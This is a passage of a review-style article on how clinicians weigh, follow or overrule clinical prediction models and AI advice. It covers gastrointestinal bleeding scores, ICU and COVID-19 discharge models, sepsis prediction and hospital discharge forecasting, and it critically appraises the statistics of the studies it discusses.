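The same doctor can ignore correct AI advice in one case and follow wrong advice in another. In the dermatology study, physicians were wrong and CORA was right in 171 decisions, and the physicians did not adopt the correct answer in 61 of them. In another 48 decisions, the physicians were right and CORA was wrong, and they switched to CORA's answer in 17. They could tell good advice from bad to some extent, since they followed it about two-thirds of the time when it was right and one-third of the time when it was wrong. Unless they get better at telling the difference, trusting AI more will lead them to miss fewer corrections but also to change more right answers to wrong ones.

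Averages also combine clinicians who behave differently. A third of the Danish GPs hardly used the AI tool, and many of the others gave a positive result its full weight. Doctors at a hospital with a similar mix would give predictions too little weight on average, but some could still follow a wrong one.

The form of the output probably matters too. The Danish GPs saw a single result with no reasons. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), a study of how physicians perceive diagnoses from language models, traces much of their scepticism to the lack of visible evidence for the conclusion. Some of that scepticism is sound. In one of the study's cases, a model recommended a large infusion of fluid for a patient with kidney injury after heart failure, although extra fluid can overload a weak heart. But a fluent answer with references shows visible evidence even when it is wrong. In the experiment with biased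 models, clinicians had explanations that exposed the error and still did not recover from it. Doctors may treat an explanation mainly as a sign that the system is competent, and seldom check whether it supports the conclusion.

Doctors' confidence may also explain part of the difference. GPs often see urinary infections and have firm views about them, whereas many language-model trials use puzzling cases where doctors welcome help. The radiologists' results only partly fit this explanation. CheXpert helped them when they were unsure, but it also led them away from correct judgements they had been confident in. None of these experiments varied the difficulty of the case and the form of the output separately, so nobody yet knows how much each contributes.

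Nearly all of this evidence comes from written cases or old scans, so participants can't go back to the bedside, repeat a test or ask a colleague. Moving a slider also takes less effort than starting a treatment, and some hospital trials have found that accurate scores did not change treatment. The Danish researchers could not say whether the extra antibiotics were a mistake, because an invented patient has no true infection status.

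Some evidence suggests that the experiments capture real habits. Danish GPs who prescribed more in the written cases tended to work in clinics that prescribed more to comparable real patients. The radiologists in the X-ray experiment were about as accurate as those who had originally read the scans at Stanford.

The results that depend on how often the AI was wrong are the least transferable to other settings. In the trials with planted errors, half of the recommendations some physicians received were faulty, whereas the advice that reviewers checked in the Kenyan trial was mostly sound. Fewer errors would cause less total harm, but doctors who rarely catch a tool's mistakes may stop looking for them, which would make each remaining error more likely to reach the patient.

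## When a clinician should overrule a prediction

Overruling a prediction tends to help when the clinician knows something relevant that the model lacks, such as a fever that began an hour ago. If the clinician has the same facts as the model and only weighs them differently, overruling tends to hurt, because the model's weights come from thousands of patients with recorded outcomes. A doctor has treated fewer patients and often never learns how they fared after leaving.

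By Bayes' rule, a fact should move a doctor away from a prediction only if, among patients with that same prediction, it is more common (or less common) in those who go on to have the event than in those who don't. If the prediction already accounts correctly for a fact, the doctor should not adjust for it again, however alarming it looks.

The rule is hard to test on real decisions because nobody records everything a doctor knew. One way around this is to find patients whom a model cannot distinguish and test whether doctors can.

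### Doctors' decisions about patients with the same score

When a patient arrives at an emergency department with bleeding from the gut, a doctor must decide whether to admit them. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, which runs from 0 to 23, helps with this decision. It assigns points for nine items: blood urea nitrogen, haemoglobin, blood pressure, pulse, heart failure, liver disease, black stools from digested blood (melena), fainting, and sex. American and international guidelines say that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home and have further tests later.

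Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, studied 3,617 such patients from three hospitals in one academic health system. A patient had an adverse outcome if they needed urgent hospital treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and were readmitted within 30 days. About 42% did.

The researchers first grouped patients who matched on all nine items. No formula that uses only those items can separate patients within a group. If the patients whom doctors admitted still did worse than the ones they sent home, the doctors must have been using other information. A random 80% of the patients formed 669 groups, and the doctors' decisions seemed to correlate with outcomes within them. But most groups held only a handful of patients, and with so many comparisons some will look convincing by chance.

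Alur and colleagues then grouped patients by total score, which gave far fewer and larger groups. At most scores, including those just above and below the usual cut-off for admission, the doctors' decisions still predicted who would have an adverse outcome. The decisions therefore contained information that the score didn't, but a better formula might have extracted the same information from the nine items that make up the score.

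The third grouping was a compromise. Alur and colleagues looked for groups in which no model from a chosen family could predict the outcome to any useful extent. In symbols, a group qualifies if

|Cov(f(X), Y)| ≤ α for every model f in the family

where X is the patient's data, Y is 1 for an adverse outcome and 0 otherwise, and α is a small number. The family consisted of decision trees that ask at most three questions in a row about the nine items and the total score. An algorithm sorted the patients into seven groups that approximately met this condition. In the 724 patients whom the researchers had held back for testing, the doctors' decisions still correlated with outcomes within the groups.

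The correlation was too weak to improve predictions much. Within a group, adding the doctor's decision to the prediction reduces the mean squared error by Cov(Y, D)² / Var(D), where Y is the outcome being predicted and D is 1 if the doctor admitted the patient and 0 if not. Because the covariance is squared, a weak relationship gives a very small gain. In the held-back patients, the error fell from 0.1442 to 0.1362, which was not a significant improvement. One reason is that the doctors admitted 86% of patients, including everyone in the highest-risk group, so their decisions couldn't help predict which patients in that group would do badly.

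Alur and colleagues also compared the doctors with simple cut-offs on the score:

| Rule | Patients admitted | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own decisions | 86% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 0 | 88% | 99% | 19% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 2 | 73% | 97% | 43% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 73% | 84% |

The doctors did slightly better than the strictest cut-off, correctly sending home a few more patients at the same sensitivity. Per 1,000 patients, a cut-off of 1 would avoid about 50 more unnecessary admissions than the doctors did and miss about four more adverse outcomes.

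A hospital could also use doctors' judgement only where it adds most. Alur and colleagues simulated a policy that left the decision to doctors in one of the seven groups and automated it in the other six. The policy's sensitivity was 97.4%. It admitted 53.6% of patients who had no adverse outcome, compared with 77.0% when doctors decided every case. Alur and colleagues warn that the policy may be unsuitable for real use, because guidelines expect a sensitivity of at least 99%.

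The study can't show what extra information the doctors used. It may have been how the patient looked, which no record contains, or something in the record that the score's nine items don't capture, such as a drug or the exact value of a test that the score reduces to a band. A larger model could use such details from the record. The outcome also depends partly on the doctor's decision, because patients must be admitted to have urgent treatment in hospital and discharged to be readmitted. Alur and colleagues point out that a gastrointestinal specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decides on treatment, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The study also did not observe doctors overruling a prediction they had seen, because it compared their ordinary decisions with a score.

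### Disagreements in intensive care

A study of discharge from intensive care seems to count against overruling. Wu, Shirley and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring timely and safe discharge from ICU*, trained a model on 17,852 admissions to the Cleveland Clinic's medical intensive care units to predict every hour whether a patient could leave without dying or returning to intensive care within 72 hours. They compared its predictions with the doctors' morning decisions over 1,986 patient-days in April and May 2020. The doctors had not seen the predictions.

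Doctors and the model agreed on 84.5% of days, but they would have agreed on about 79% if each had chosen discharge at random, while still choosing it as often as they did. On 1,590 of the 1,679 days of agreement, both favoured keeping the patient, as one would expect in intensive care. They agreed on only 89 of the 396 days when at least one of them favoured discharge.

Patients whom doctors discharged against the model's prediction were about twice as likely to die or return within 72 hours as discharged patients whom the model had rated as ready. The relative risk is 2.23 in the paper's results and 2.32 in its abstract, both with a 95% confidence interval of 1.1 to 4.9. The interval for a ratio is normally symmetric on a logarithmic scale, and the midpoint of this one is √(1.1 × 4.9) = 2.32, so 2.23 is probably a typing error. The paper's discussion describes the risk as seven times higher,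 which is outside the interval. At 48 hours the relative risk was 2.01, with an interval of 0.88 to 4.58, which includes 1 (no difference). Only 30 patients in the comparison period had an adverse event within 72 hours, so all these estimates are imprecise.

The paper is also inconsistent about how often each kind of disagreement occurred. According to the text, on 187 days doctors kept a patient whom the model rated as ready, and on 120 days they discharged a patient whom the model rated as not ready. The table appears to put the doctors in the rows and the model in the columns, which would swap the two figures. The chart review doesn't show which version is correct. Wu and colleagues describe it as covering patients whom doctors kept although the model rated them as ready, but it covers all 307 disagreements and classifies 193 of them as "medically ready", more than the 187 reported in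 the text.

Even if the doubled risk is right, it doesn't show that the doctors were wrong to discharge these patients. They may have accepted a higher risk because another patient needed the bed. Comparing the patients' outcomes with the model's predictions would be a better test, but this model's percentages are a poor basis for it. Wu and colleagues call its calibration good, but they report a Brier score (the mean squared error of the probabilities) of 0.254, slightly worse than the 0.25 that a model would score by giving every patient a 50% chance.

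The reasons for disagreement fit the rule better than the headline result does. In 61 of the 307 cases, the chart showed a clinical need to stay, such as a procedure due that day or new delirium. In about 25, the model had wrong or outdated data, and the patient was on dialysis, drugs to support blood pressure or a high level of oxygen. These facts, which the model lacked, justify overruling it. Wu and colleagues attributed another 28 cases to the "physician comfort zone". Some of these doctors wanted to keep watching the blood pressure or were worried by an abnormal laboratory result, although the model already used both kinds of data. Most of the remaining patients left later the same day, so many of the disagreements were about the time of discharge rather than whether the patient was fit to go.

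### Clinicians with the same data as the model

According to the second half of the rule, clinicians will do badly when they have no information beyond what the model has. Orfanoudaki, Saghafian and colleagues tested this in *Algorithm, Human, or the Centaur* with 38 clinicians at the Mayo Clinic. The clinicians saw the same data as the model and estimated the probability that a transplant patient would return to hospital within 30 days. The model's AUROC for these patients was 0.89, while the clinicians' was 0.55, barely better than chance.

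The clinicians then saw the model's prediction and could revise their estimate. On average they moved 36% of the way towards it, and their AUROC rose to 0.61. The transplant specialists moved 54% of the way, and their AUROC rose from 0.65 to 0.88, while the endocrinology staff moved 26% of the way and hardly improved. The whole study had only 125 assessments, so the subgroups were small, but the specialists' result suggests that overruling the model less can bring a clinician close to its accuracy.

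The clinicians' choice of facts explains some of the gap. They relied on average blood sugar and whether the patient had a history of diabetes, while the model gave more weight to unusually high and low readings during the stay, which were also on the form.

Orfanoudaki and colleagues found some value in how clinicians weigh the data. They built a formula that imitated the clinicians' estimates and fed its output to the model, which raised the model's AUROC by 2.42%. So re-weighing data the model already has can help a little. But this gain came from applying the clinicians' average reasoning consistently to every patient, not from one doctor overruling one prediction.

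In *Comparing Clinical Judgment with MySurgeryRisk Algorithm for Preoperative Risk Assessment* (Brennan, Puri and colleagues, 2018), 20 intensive care doctors estimated the risk of six surgical complications in 150 past cases, using the same records as the algorithm. The algorithm was significantly more accurate for every complication except cardiovascular ones. In 8% of the comparisons, the two estimates differed by at least 40 percentage points and fell on opposite sides of the line between low and high risk. In these disagreements, the algorithm was usually right when the patient did not develop the complication. When the patient did, it was right about kidney injury, long stays in intensive care and prolonged ventilation. So a doctor who strongly disagrees with a good model, and has no information the model lacks, is more likely to be wrong than right.

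Clinicians do better against a risk score when they have met the patient and the score is crude. The LACE index predicts readmission from length of stay, the urgency of the admission, other illnesses and recent emergency visits. In *Clinicians can independently predict 30-day hospital readmissions*, hospital staff predicted readmission for 359 patients being discharged from a general medicine service. Senior doctors had an AUROC of 0.69, junior doctors 0.64 and nurses 0.63, compared with 0.62 for LACE. *Predicting hospital readmission risk* compared LACE with the judgement of primary care providers and seems to favour the index. Readmission rates in the low, medium and high categories were 9%, 15% and 25% for LACE, and 12%, 14% and 21% for the providers' categories. Only the LACE trend was statistically significant, but with about 200 patients the difference between the two could easily be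 due to chance.

These comparisons differ in both the quality of the model and what the clinicians knew, so they can't separate the two effects. The Mayo and Florida clinicians also judged patients they knew only from written information. Their scores are a fair measure of how well clinicians weigh a fixed set of facts, but not of how well they judge a patient in front of them.

### Missed and needless tests for heart attack

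A doctor's decision that seems wrong based on a model's prediction might reflect something the doctor saw. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) therefore checked what happened to patients instead of assuming their model was right. They used 246,265 emergency visits to a large American hospital and trained a model to predict whether a test for a blocked heart artery would be positive. They used the model to pick out patients whose doctors might have made mistakes, then looked at test results and later health.

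They found mistakes in both directions. Doctors tested many patients who were predictably at low risk. Testing as a whole cost $89,714 per year of life saved, which many health economists would accept, but 62% of the tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved. Doctors also left many high-risk patients untested. Over the next 30 days these patients had serious heart problems at rates well above the level at which guidelines call for testing, and a third of those events led to death.

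Payment for each test could explain why a hospital tests too much, but it can't easily explain why the same hospital also tests too little. Finding both suggests that doctors misjudged the risk. Their decisions fitted a simpler model of risk than the one that best predicted the results, and they gave too much weight to chest pain and other typical symptoms. A patient whose symptoms don't resemble a textbook heart attack may therefore be at higher risk than the doctor thinks. "This doesn't look like a heart attack" is a weak reason to overrule a prediction of high risk if the model's inputs already include the symptoms.

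For some patients, the doctors had ECG tracings that the main model lacked. In a subset of patients with tracings, adding them to the model lowered the predicted risk for all of the highest-risk untested patients. The model had therefore overestimated the risk for patients whom doctors had chosen not to test, as the first half of the rule implies. But this doesn't excuse all the missed tests, because many of the high-risk untested patients never had an ECG.

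Stronger evidence comes from differences between shifts. Some teams test more than others, and a patient's arrival time determines which team they see. High-risk patients who arrived during the shifts that tested most were 2.5 percentage points, or 32%, less likely to die over the following year. More testing made no significant difference to patients on average. The doctors in this study saw no predictions, so the study identifies errors that a prediction could correct but doesn't show that doctors would accept the correction.

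### When the model repeats the clinician's judgement

A clinician can also be wrong to feel reassured when a model's prediction matches their own. Suppose a doctor suspects a heart attack and orders a troponin test, which detects damage to heart muscle. A model that has learned that such orders often precede a heart attack raises the patient's risk score before the result is back. The high score makes the doctor more confident, but it rose because of the doctor's own suspicion. This is false confirmation, and treating the score as an independent second opinion is correlation neglect.

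Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, measured how much a model can learn from doctors' actions alone. They used billing records from 42.9 million hospital admissions, which listed the tests, drugs and services of the first day but no test results or vital signs. They compared their models with published ones that used the full health record:

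| Outcome | AUROC, billing records | AUROC, full health record |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Stay of seven days or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

Models given only what doctors did and basic facts about the patient and the hospital came close to the accuracy of models given the full record. High accuracy therefore doesn't show whether a full-record model works by copying doctors, since it could reach similar accuracy from vital signs and test results. Even the hour of a test is informative. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues cite a finding that patients with a normal white blood cell count taken at an unusual time were less likely to survive three years than patients with an abnormal count, probably because a doctor who orders blood tests in the middle of the night is already worried.

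Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested an early version of a widely used sepsis model from the health record company Epic. The model's AUROC was 0.62 across all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. Some of those predictions came after the first sign that clinicians were already planning treatment. Without them, leaving only predictions that could still have made a difference, the AUROC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

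Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* why the usual checks miss this problem. Developers look for data leakage, where a model uses information from after the moment of prediction, such as a discharge code. A blood test order is already in the record when the model runs, so using it is legitimate. But the order exists only because someone was suspicious, so a model that depends on it will be weakest when nobody is. Removing orders from the data doesn't fully solve this, because a worried team also measures blood pressure more often.

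The problem varies between models. Yang and colleagues describe a 2026 evaluation of an updated Epic sepsis model. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and dropped only to 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures. A doctor may have suspected sepsis for some time before placing an order, so even this test can't prove that the model detected it first. But the early version's poor result clearly doesn't apply to the new one.

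A clinician can often tell roughly from the times in the record whether a prediction is independent of the team's own suspicions. A sepsis score that was high before anyone ordered blood cultures is fairly independent evidence, but one that rose only afterwards adds little to what the team already thought.

A clinician can also have good reason to overrule a prediction that reflects clinicians' own earlier suspicions. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a doctor who suspects a disease, orders a test and gets a normal result. The doctor rules the disease out because of the result, but a model that relies mainly on the order may still predict a high risk based on the outdated suspicion.

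### A procedure for overruling

The evidence supports a procedure in which the clinician identifies a relevant fact that the prediction leaves out, judges whether it raises or lowers the risk and by roughly how much, records the reason for overruling, and later reviews the overruled predictions against outcomes. No trial has tested the whole procedure.

A 58-year-old man comes to the emergency department with black stools. His blood pressure, pulse and blood tests are normal, and he has no heart failure or liver disease and hasn't fainted. His Glasgow-Blatchford score is 1, all from the black stools, so under the guidelines he could go home, but the doctor is uneasy and wants to admit him. In Alur and colleagues' data, 20% of patients scored 0 or 1, and they accounted for about 2% of the adverse outcomes. Since 42% of all patients had an adverse outcome, the risk for these low-scoring patients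 was about 0.02 × 0.42 / 0.20, or 4%.

The first step is to name a fact that the score lacks. The man mentions that he started taking an anticoagulant, a drug that slows clotting, three weeks ago, and the score has no item for anticoagulants. The black stools don't qualify as a missing fact because the score already counts them, and neither does a pulse at the upper end of normal.

Next the doctor estimates how much the anticoagulant raises the patient's risk by making bleeding harder to stop. If anticoagulants are twice as common among low-scoring patients who come to harm as among those who don't, the odds of harm double from 4:96 to 8:96, a risk of about 8%. A doctor who would admit anyone above 5% should then admit him. If the drugs are only 1.2 times as common, the risk is just under 5% and he can still go home. The doctor will rarely know the true ratio, but trying two plausible values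 shows whether the decision depends on it.

A different fact could lower the risk. If the man takes iron tablets, which turn stools black, he may not be bleeding at all. But a clinician needs firmer evidence to discharge a patient against a prediction than to admit one, because a missed bleed usually harms the patient more than a night in hospital.

Sometimes a doctor feels that a patient looks ill but can't say why. The doctors in Alur and colleagues' study evidently used information that the score lacked, and they might not have been able to put all of it into words. A rule that let doctors overrule a score only for reasons they could name would exclude some of that information. A sensible response is to look for evidence by examining the patient again or repeating the haemoglobin test after a few hours. An early haemoglobin test can be normal despite heavy bleeding, so a repeat may provide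 evidence that others can check.

A doctor who overrules a score should write one line in the record before the outcome is known, such as "Score 1, admitted because of a new anticoagulant, which the score does not include." Doctors who overrule on instinct should record that they did so. If they add the reason afterwards, they will tend to remember a better one than they had at the time.

Finally, the department compares patients whose predictions doctors overruled with other patients who had the same score, separately for each reason. For low scorers whom doctors admitted, it checks whether they needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, because most would have gone home well even if they hadn't been admitted. For high scorers whom doctors sent home, it checks whether they died or were readmitted. Among 100 low scorers admitted because of an anticoagulant, about four would have an adverse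 outcome if the drug made no difference and about eight if it doubled the odds, so a department would need several hundred such cases to reliably tell which is true. If patients with a given reason do no worse than others with the same score, doctors should stop using that reason to overrule predictions. If they consistently do worse, the developers should add that factor to the model.

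## Using a low-risk prediction to decide on discharge

A low predicted risk doesn't settle whether a patient can go home. The prediction may concern the wrong event, the risk may still be too high, or the patient may need oxygen that nobody can deliver before Monday. Before acting on the prediction, a clinician should:

1. establish which event the model predicts, and over what period
2. compare the risk with a threshold that the department fixed beforehand
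3. check for facts the model lacks, such as another illness, a need for oxygen or nobody at home to help
4. arrange follow-up
5. record the decision.

Most trials have tested several of these steps at once, which makes it hard to say how much each one contributes.

### What the prediction covers and what it leaves out

A short risk label makes it easy to overlook what the model predicts. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the New York hospital system NYU Langone built a model that marked patients with the disease green, orange or red. Green meant that the model predicted no adverse event within 96 hours, as Razavian, Major and colleagues (2020) explain in *A validated, real-time prediction model for favorable outcomes in hospitalized COVID-19 patients*. Recovery from COVID-19 takes longer than four days, and in a later trial at the same hospitals, about one in five of the scored patients who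 left alive returned within 30 days. The prediction was also based on patients who were mostly still receiving hospital care, so it describes risk under treatment, which may differ from risk at home.

Other tools predict different things. A heart failure score tested in Ontario hospitals predicts death, so a patient with a low score could still return the next week, short of breath. A forecast that a patient will leave within 48 hours predicts what the staff will do, rather than a medical risk.

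The third step depends on the model's inputs. The NYU model used 14 variables, all vital signs, blood tests or measures of oxygen support. Before launch, medical students and physicians reviewed the charts of 30 patients with a green score. The treating team already regarded 23 of them as low-risk or was starting to consider discharging them. The other seven typically had an active problem unrelated to COVID-19, such as an untreated dental abscess.

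A patient with a green score could still need oxygen, even though oxygen use was an input to the model. By the published coefficients, a patient on up to 3 litres a minute through a nasal tube gets almost the same score as an otherwise identical patient breathing room air. Whether such a patient can leave depends on who will manage the oxygen at home, and early in the pandemic local home health agencies refused to do so for people with COVID-19. The model also overestimated the risk for some patients who used a breathing machine at night for long-standing sleep apnoea. It could not distinguish them from patients whose lungs were failing, so they had orange or red scores when they went home.

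How much risk is acceptable at discharge depends on the follow-up. A patient who gets worse at home suffers less if a nurse phones the next morning than if nobody notices for three days. The clinician should therefore book the follow-up before deciding, and require a lower predicted risk if there is no follow-up.

The record should include the prediction, when it was made, the threshold, any facts the model lacked, and the follow-up date. Without these details, a hospital can't later tell whether the prediction affected the decision to discharge. NYU had this problem in its trial.

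### How low the risk has to be

The threshold follows from comparing two courses of action. Take keeping the patient for now as the baseline, worth zero. A safe early discharge gains B, which includes a night in the patient's own bed, less exposure to hospital infections and a free bed for somebody else. A failed early discharge costs H, the extra harm the patient suffers because they got worse at home instead of on the ward. If the probability of failure is p, discharge is worth on average

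(1 − p) × B − p × H

Discharge is the better choice when this is above zero. Rearranging gives

p < B / (B + H)

If the harm of a failed discharge is 49 times the benefit of a safe one, the risk threshold for discharge is 1/50, or 2%. Among 100 patients discharged at a 2% risk, 98 benefit and two are harmed, and the two harms together equal the 98 benefits.

The data can supply p, but B and H are value judgements, and people will disagree about them. The formula shows what a given threshold implies about B and H, and why the threshold has to change with circumstances. If good follow-up reduces the harm of a failed discharge from 49B to 24B, the threshold doubles to 4%. If the hospital is full and freeing a bed brings twice the benefit, the threshold rises to almost 4%. A department can agree in advance on one threshold for ordinary days and another for days when patients are waiting in corridors.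 Otherwise, staff under pressure on a busy night will probably raise the threshold without anyone having decided how far.

Here, p is the probability of a bad outcome that staying in hospital would have prevented or made less severe. If a patient would have deteriorated in hospital too, and a prompt return leads to the same treatment and the same result, early discharge does little harm and the deterioration doesn't count towards p. Few models predict p directly.

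### What NYU's green label meant

The NYU team chose the cut-off for green so that at least 90% of green predictions would be correct. Under the formula, accepting a 10% risk means treating the harm of a failed discharge as nine times the benefit of a safe one. In its first ten days on the wards in May 2020, the model made 109,913 predictions for 445 patients, and 41% of them were green. No adverse event followed within 96 hours in 93.3% of the green predictions, somewhat better than the target.

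The 7% is a share of green predictions, not of patients, because the model made a new prediction every half hour. A stable patient who waits a week for a nursing home place contributes 336 correct green predictions, while one who turns green and needs intensive care 12 hours later contributes 24 wrong ones. The share of green patients who got worse could therefore differ considerably from 7%.

Razavian and colleagues counted four kinds of adverse event within the 96 hours:

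- death or discharge to a hospice
- admission to intensive care
- substantial oxygen support, meaning a ventilator, a face mask, a high-flow device or more than 6 litres a minute through a nasal tube
- for patients who had already left, a return to the emergency department or readmission.

Only patients who have left the hospital can be readmitted. The other events mostly happened to patients who were still in hospital, and most would presumably have happened wherever the patient was, since going home doesn't make pneumonia progress. Among all 445 patients, 156 needed substantial oxygen support, 88 went to intensive care, 32 died, and 8 left and were readmitted within 96 hours (some patients appear in more than one group). The events among green patients were probably milder overall, but readmissions were likely a minority there too.

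The 7% overstates the harm that discharge would cause, because the hospital didn't prevent these events either. It better estimates how many patients would have needed a hospital again within four days. Being at home would delay their treatment, which might matter little for someone whose oxygen level falls gradually over a day but be fatal for someone who collapses alone at night.

With a threshold of 2%, a green label is not enough to justify discharge. The relevant risk would fall from 6.7% to 2% only if being at home made no difference in about 70% of the events. If every event counts, discharging at 6.7% makes sense only when the harm from a failed discharge is less than 14 times the benefit of a safe one.

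The colour label also hides differences between patients. Orange predictions preceded an adverse event 28% of the time, and a patient who is barely green is closer in risk to one who is barely orange than to the safest green patients. The screen also showed a score from 0 to 100, where lower scores meant lower risk and green ran up to about 18. A clinician comparing a patient with a threshold should use the score, but it is easy to misread. In the example screen in NYU Rapid RCT Lab's *COVID-19 Predictive Model*, the column heading is "Covid-19 Low Risk of Adverse Events", yet one patient under it has a score of 100, the highest risk.

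Part of the model's accuracy came from easy cases. Patients already on a ventilator or a face mask tend to stay on it, and this counted as an adverse event. In the test on past patients, the AUROC was about 0.95 for all patients but 0.78 when the researchers left out periods of substantial oxygen support. The lower figure is the relevant one for discharge, because patients on that much support were not being considered for it.

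### Showing the score to doctors

NYU tested whether displaying the score would get low-risk patients home sooner. *Evaluating the Effect of a COVID-19 Predictive Model to Facilitate Discharge* (Major, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the trial, which ran at four hospitals from May to December 2020. The software randomly assigned patients to have their score displayed or marked "Hidden". The main analysis covered 1,010 patients whose score turned green at least once, who needed no intensive care and who left hospital alive. The safety figures cover a larger group that includes patients whose score never turned green.

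| | Score shown | Score hidden | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median stay after first green score | 3.18 days | 3.23 days | 0.8 |
| Median whole stay | 4.20 days | 4.50 days | 0.8 |
| Returned within 30 days of discharge | 20.9% (138 of 661) | 18.0% (115 of 640) | 0.2 |
| Died within 30 days of discharge | 1.2% (8 of 661) | 0.5% (3 of 640) | 0.2 |
| Died in hospital or went to a hospice | 7.0% (50 of 713) | 9.0% (63 of 702) | 0.2 |

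The score made no detectable difference to length of stay. Major and colleagues call the score safe, although a trial of this size could have missed a modest increase in returns to hospital.

They offer eight explanations for the result. Several are reasons why a patient at low risk of COVID-19 complications might not be ready to leave. The model did not account for other illnesses, and only about half of the patients had a main diagnosis that matched COVID-19. Doctors might not regard a low-risk patient as stable if they still had a fever or needed oxygen. Patients also waited for reasons that a prediction could not change, such as some nursing homes refusing to accept anyone who still tested positive.

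Other explanations concern the clinicians. Some may have distrusted the score or stopped using it after seeing an incorrect prediction. Others may have learned which patients did well, partly from seeing the scores, and applied that knowledge to patients whose scores were hidden.

The remaining explanations are about how NYU introduced the tool. NYU's emails and presentations about it competed with many other messages about COVID-19. Nobody was assigned to look for green patients and press for their discharge. The display was also passive, so a doctor who checked it once each morning could learn of a change to green almost a day late, and the trial was looking for a reduction of only half a day.

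The evidence for low use is the most direct. At one hospital, 22 hospitalists (doctors who specialise in inpatients) regularly treated people with COVID-19, but only five had added the score to a patient list. Across the system, staff opened the report containing the score about four times per patient per week. Low use also makes it less likely that doctors learned from the visible scores and treated both groups alike, because they rarely saw the scores. But Major and colleagues couldn't check whether patients went home sooner when their doctors did look at the score, because the usage logs didn't identify users or patients.

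Using the label more might not have helped much. For half of the patients, it first turned green within about ten hours of admission, and the typical patient then stayed three more days. A label that turns green that early doesn't help the team choose which day to discharge the patient.

The number of COVID-19 patients also fell after the first surge. The developers had trained the model on data from the surge, when the hospitals needed every bed. Once beds were available, doctors preferred to keep low-risk patients under observation and wean them off oxygen before discharge. B in the formula had fallen, so the threshold should have fallen too. Some doctors who kept green patients may therefore have been acting reasonably.

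NYU planned to withdraw the model. For future tools, Major and colleagues want a record of who saw a prediction and what they did next. They also suggest that care coordinators could watch for patients whose prediction turns green (low risk) and prompt their discharge.

### Forecasting the day of discharge

*Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at a Large Hospital Network* (Na, Villalobos Carballo and colleagues, 2023) describes models used by a network of seven hospitals in Connecticut. Every morning, the models estimated the probability that each patient would leave alive within 24 or 48 hours. Doctors, nurses and case managers used these estimates in their daily review of patients, where the team also enters an expected discharge date. Another model predicted whether the patient would need services at home or a place in a nursing or rehabilitation facility, which take time to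 arrange.

The models predicted discharges within 48 hours better than the dates the teams entered, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.83 across the hospitals compared with 0.52 to 0.69. A date entered for planning may be a poor measure of what a doctor expects, however. At the main hospital, half of the patients the team expected to leave within 48 hours did. Among those for whom the software had also raised a green alert, 72% left in that time.

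Unlike NYU's green, green here meant that a patient was likely to leave soon. At first the alert appeared when the predicted probability of discharge within 24 or 48 hours reached 50%, and about 70% of the patients it marked at the main hospital left within 48 hours. After three months the staff asked for more candidates, so the developers lowered the cut-offs to 25% for the 24-hour forecast and 40% for the 48-hour one. The alert then caught 75% of discharges instead of 60%, but only 62% of the patients it marked left within 48 hours. The lower cut-offs are sensible if an alert only prompts a case manager to start the paperwork, because a false alarm wastes about an hour. They would be dangerous if staff took green to mean that a patient was safe to go home.

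To estimate the effect on length of stay, Na and colleagues compared 15 hospital units that had fully adopted the tool by early 2023 with 12 that had not. They used the same three months of each year:

| Average stay, mid-January to mid-April | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units that adopted the tool | 4.76 days | 5.10 days | 4.98 days |
| Comparison units | 4.96 days | 5.40 days | 5.85 days |

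Between 2021 and 2023, the average stay grew by 0.22 days in the units with the tool and by 0.89 days in the others. The tool's estimated effect is the difference, a reduction of 0.67 days. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without the tool the average stay would have grown by the same amount in both groups. Stays did not get shorter in the units with the tool, so the estimated reduction depends entirely on this assumption.

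That assumption can't be checked, because doing so would require at least two years in which neither group used the tool, and five of the adopting units were already piloting it in 2022. The network also didn't choose the units at random. It started with enthusiastic physicians and picked the next hospitals partly for their willingness to experiment, and these units may have been shortening stays in other ways at the same time. On the other hand, a few doctors in the comparison units had access to the predictions, which would make the estimate too small. Na and colleagues call the analysis descriptive. It's reasonable to believe that the tool shortened stays somewhat, but the 0.67-day estimate could be quite inaccurate, as could the $55 million to $72 million a year that the network expected to gain.

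The finding on readmissions is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Patients who left with a green alert had a 30-day readmission rate about three percentage points lower than those who left without one, and a 7-day rate about one point lower. But these data come from early 2022, before the hospitals put the models into routine use, so they can't show what happens to a patient who leaves a day earlier because of an alert. Patients whose discharge is easy to predict tend to do well afterwards, probably because they are less ill.

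The Connecticut result looks better than NYU's, and two of Major and colleagues' explanations fit the difference. In Connecticut the forecasts were part of a daily meeting whose attendees could deal with practical obstacles. But only NYU's result came from a randomised trial, and such a trial in Connecticut might have found a much smaller effect.

### A heart failure score with a clinic behind it

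People with acute heart failure arrive at emergency departments short of breath because their heart can't pump well enough and fluid collects in their lungs. According to HCPLive, doctors who rely on their own judgement send some high-risk patients home and admit some low-risk patients who could manage with outpatient care.

The COACH trial (Lee, Straus and colleagues, 2023, *Trial of an Intervention to Improve Acute Heart Failure Outcomes*) tested a risk score together with a clinic that could see patients quickly. It randomised ten Ontario hospitals to different start dates. In this stepped-wedge design, every hospital began with usual care and switched to the new approach on its assigned date. The trial enrolled 5,452 patients, 2,972 before the switch and 2,480 after.

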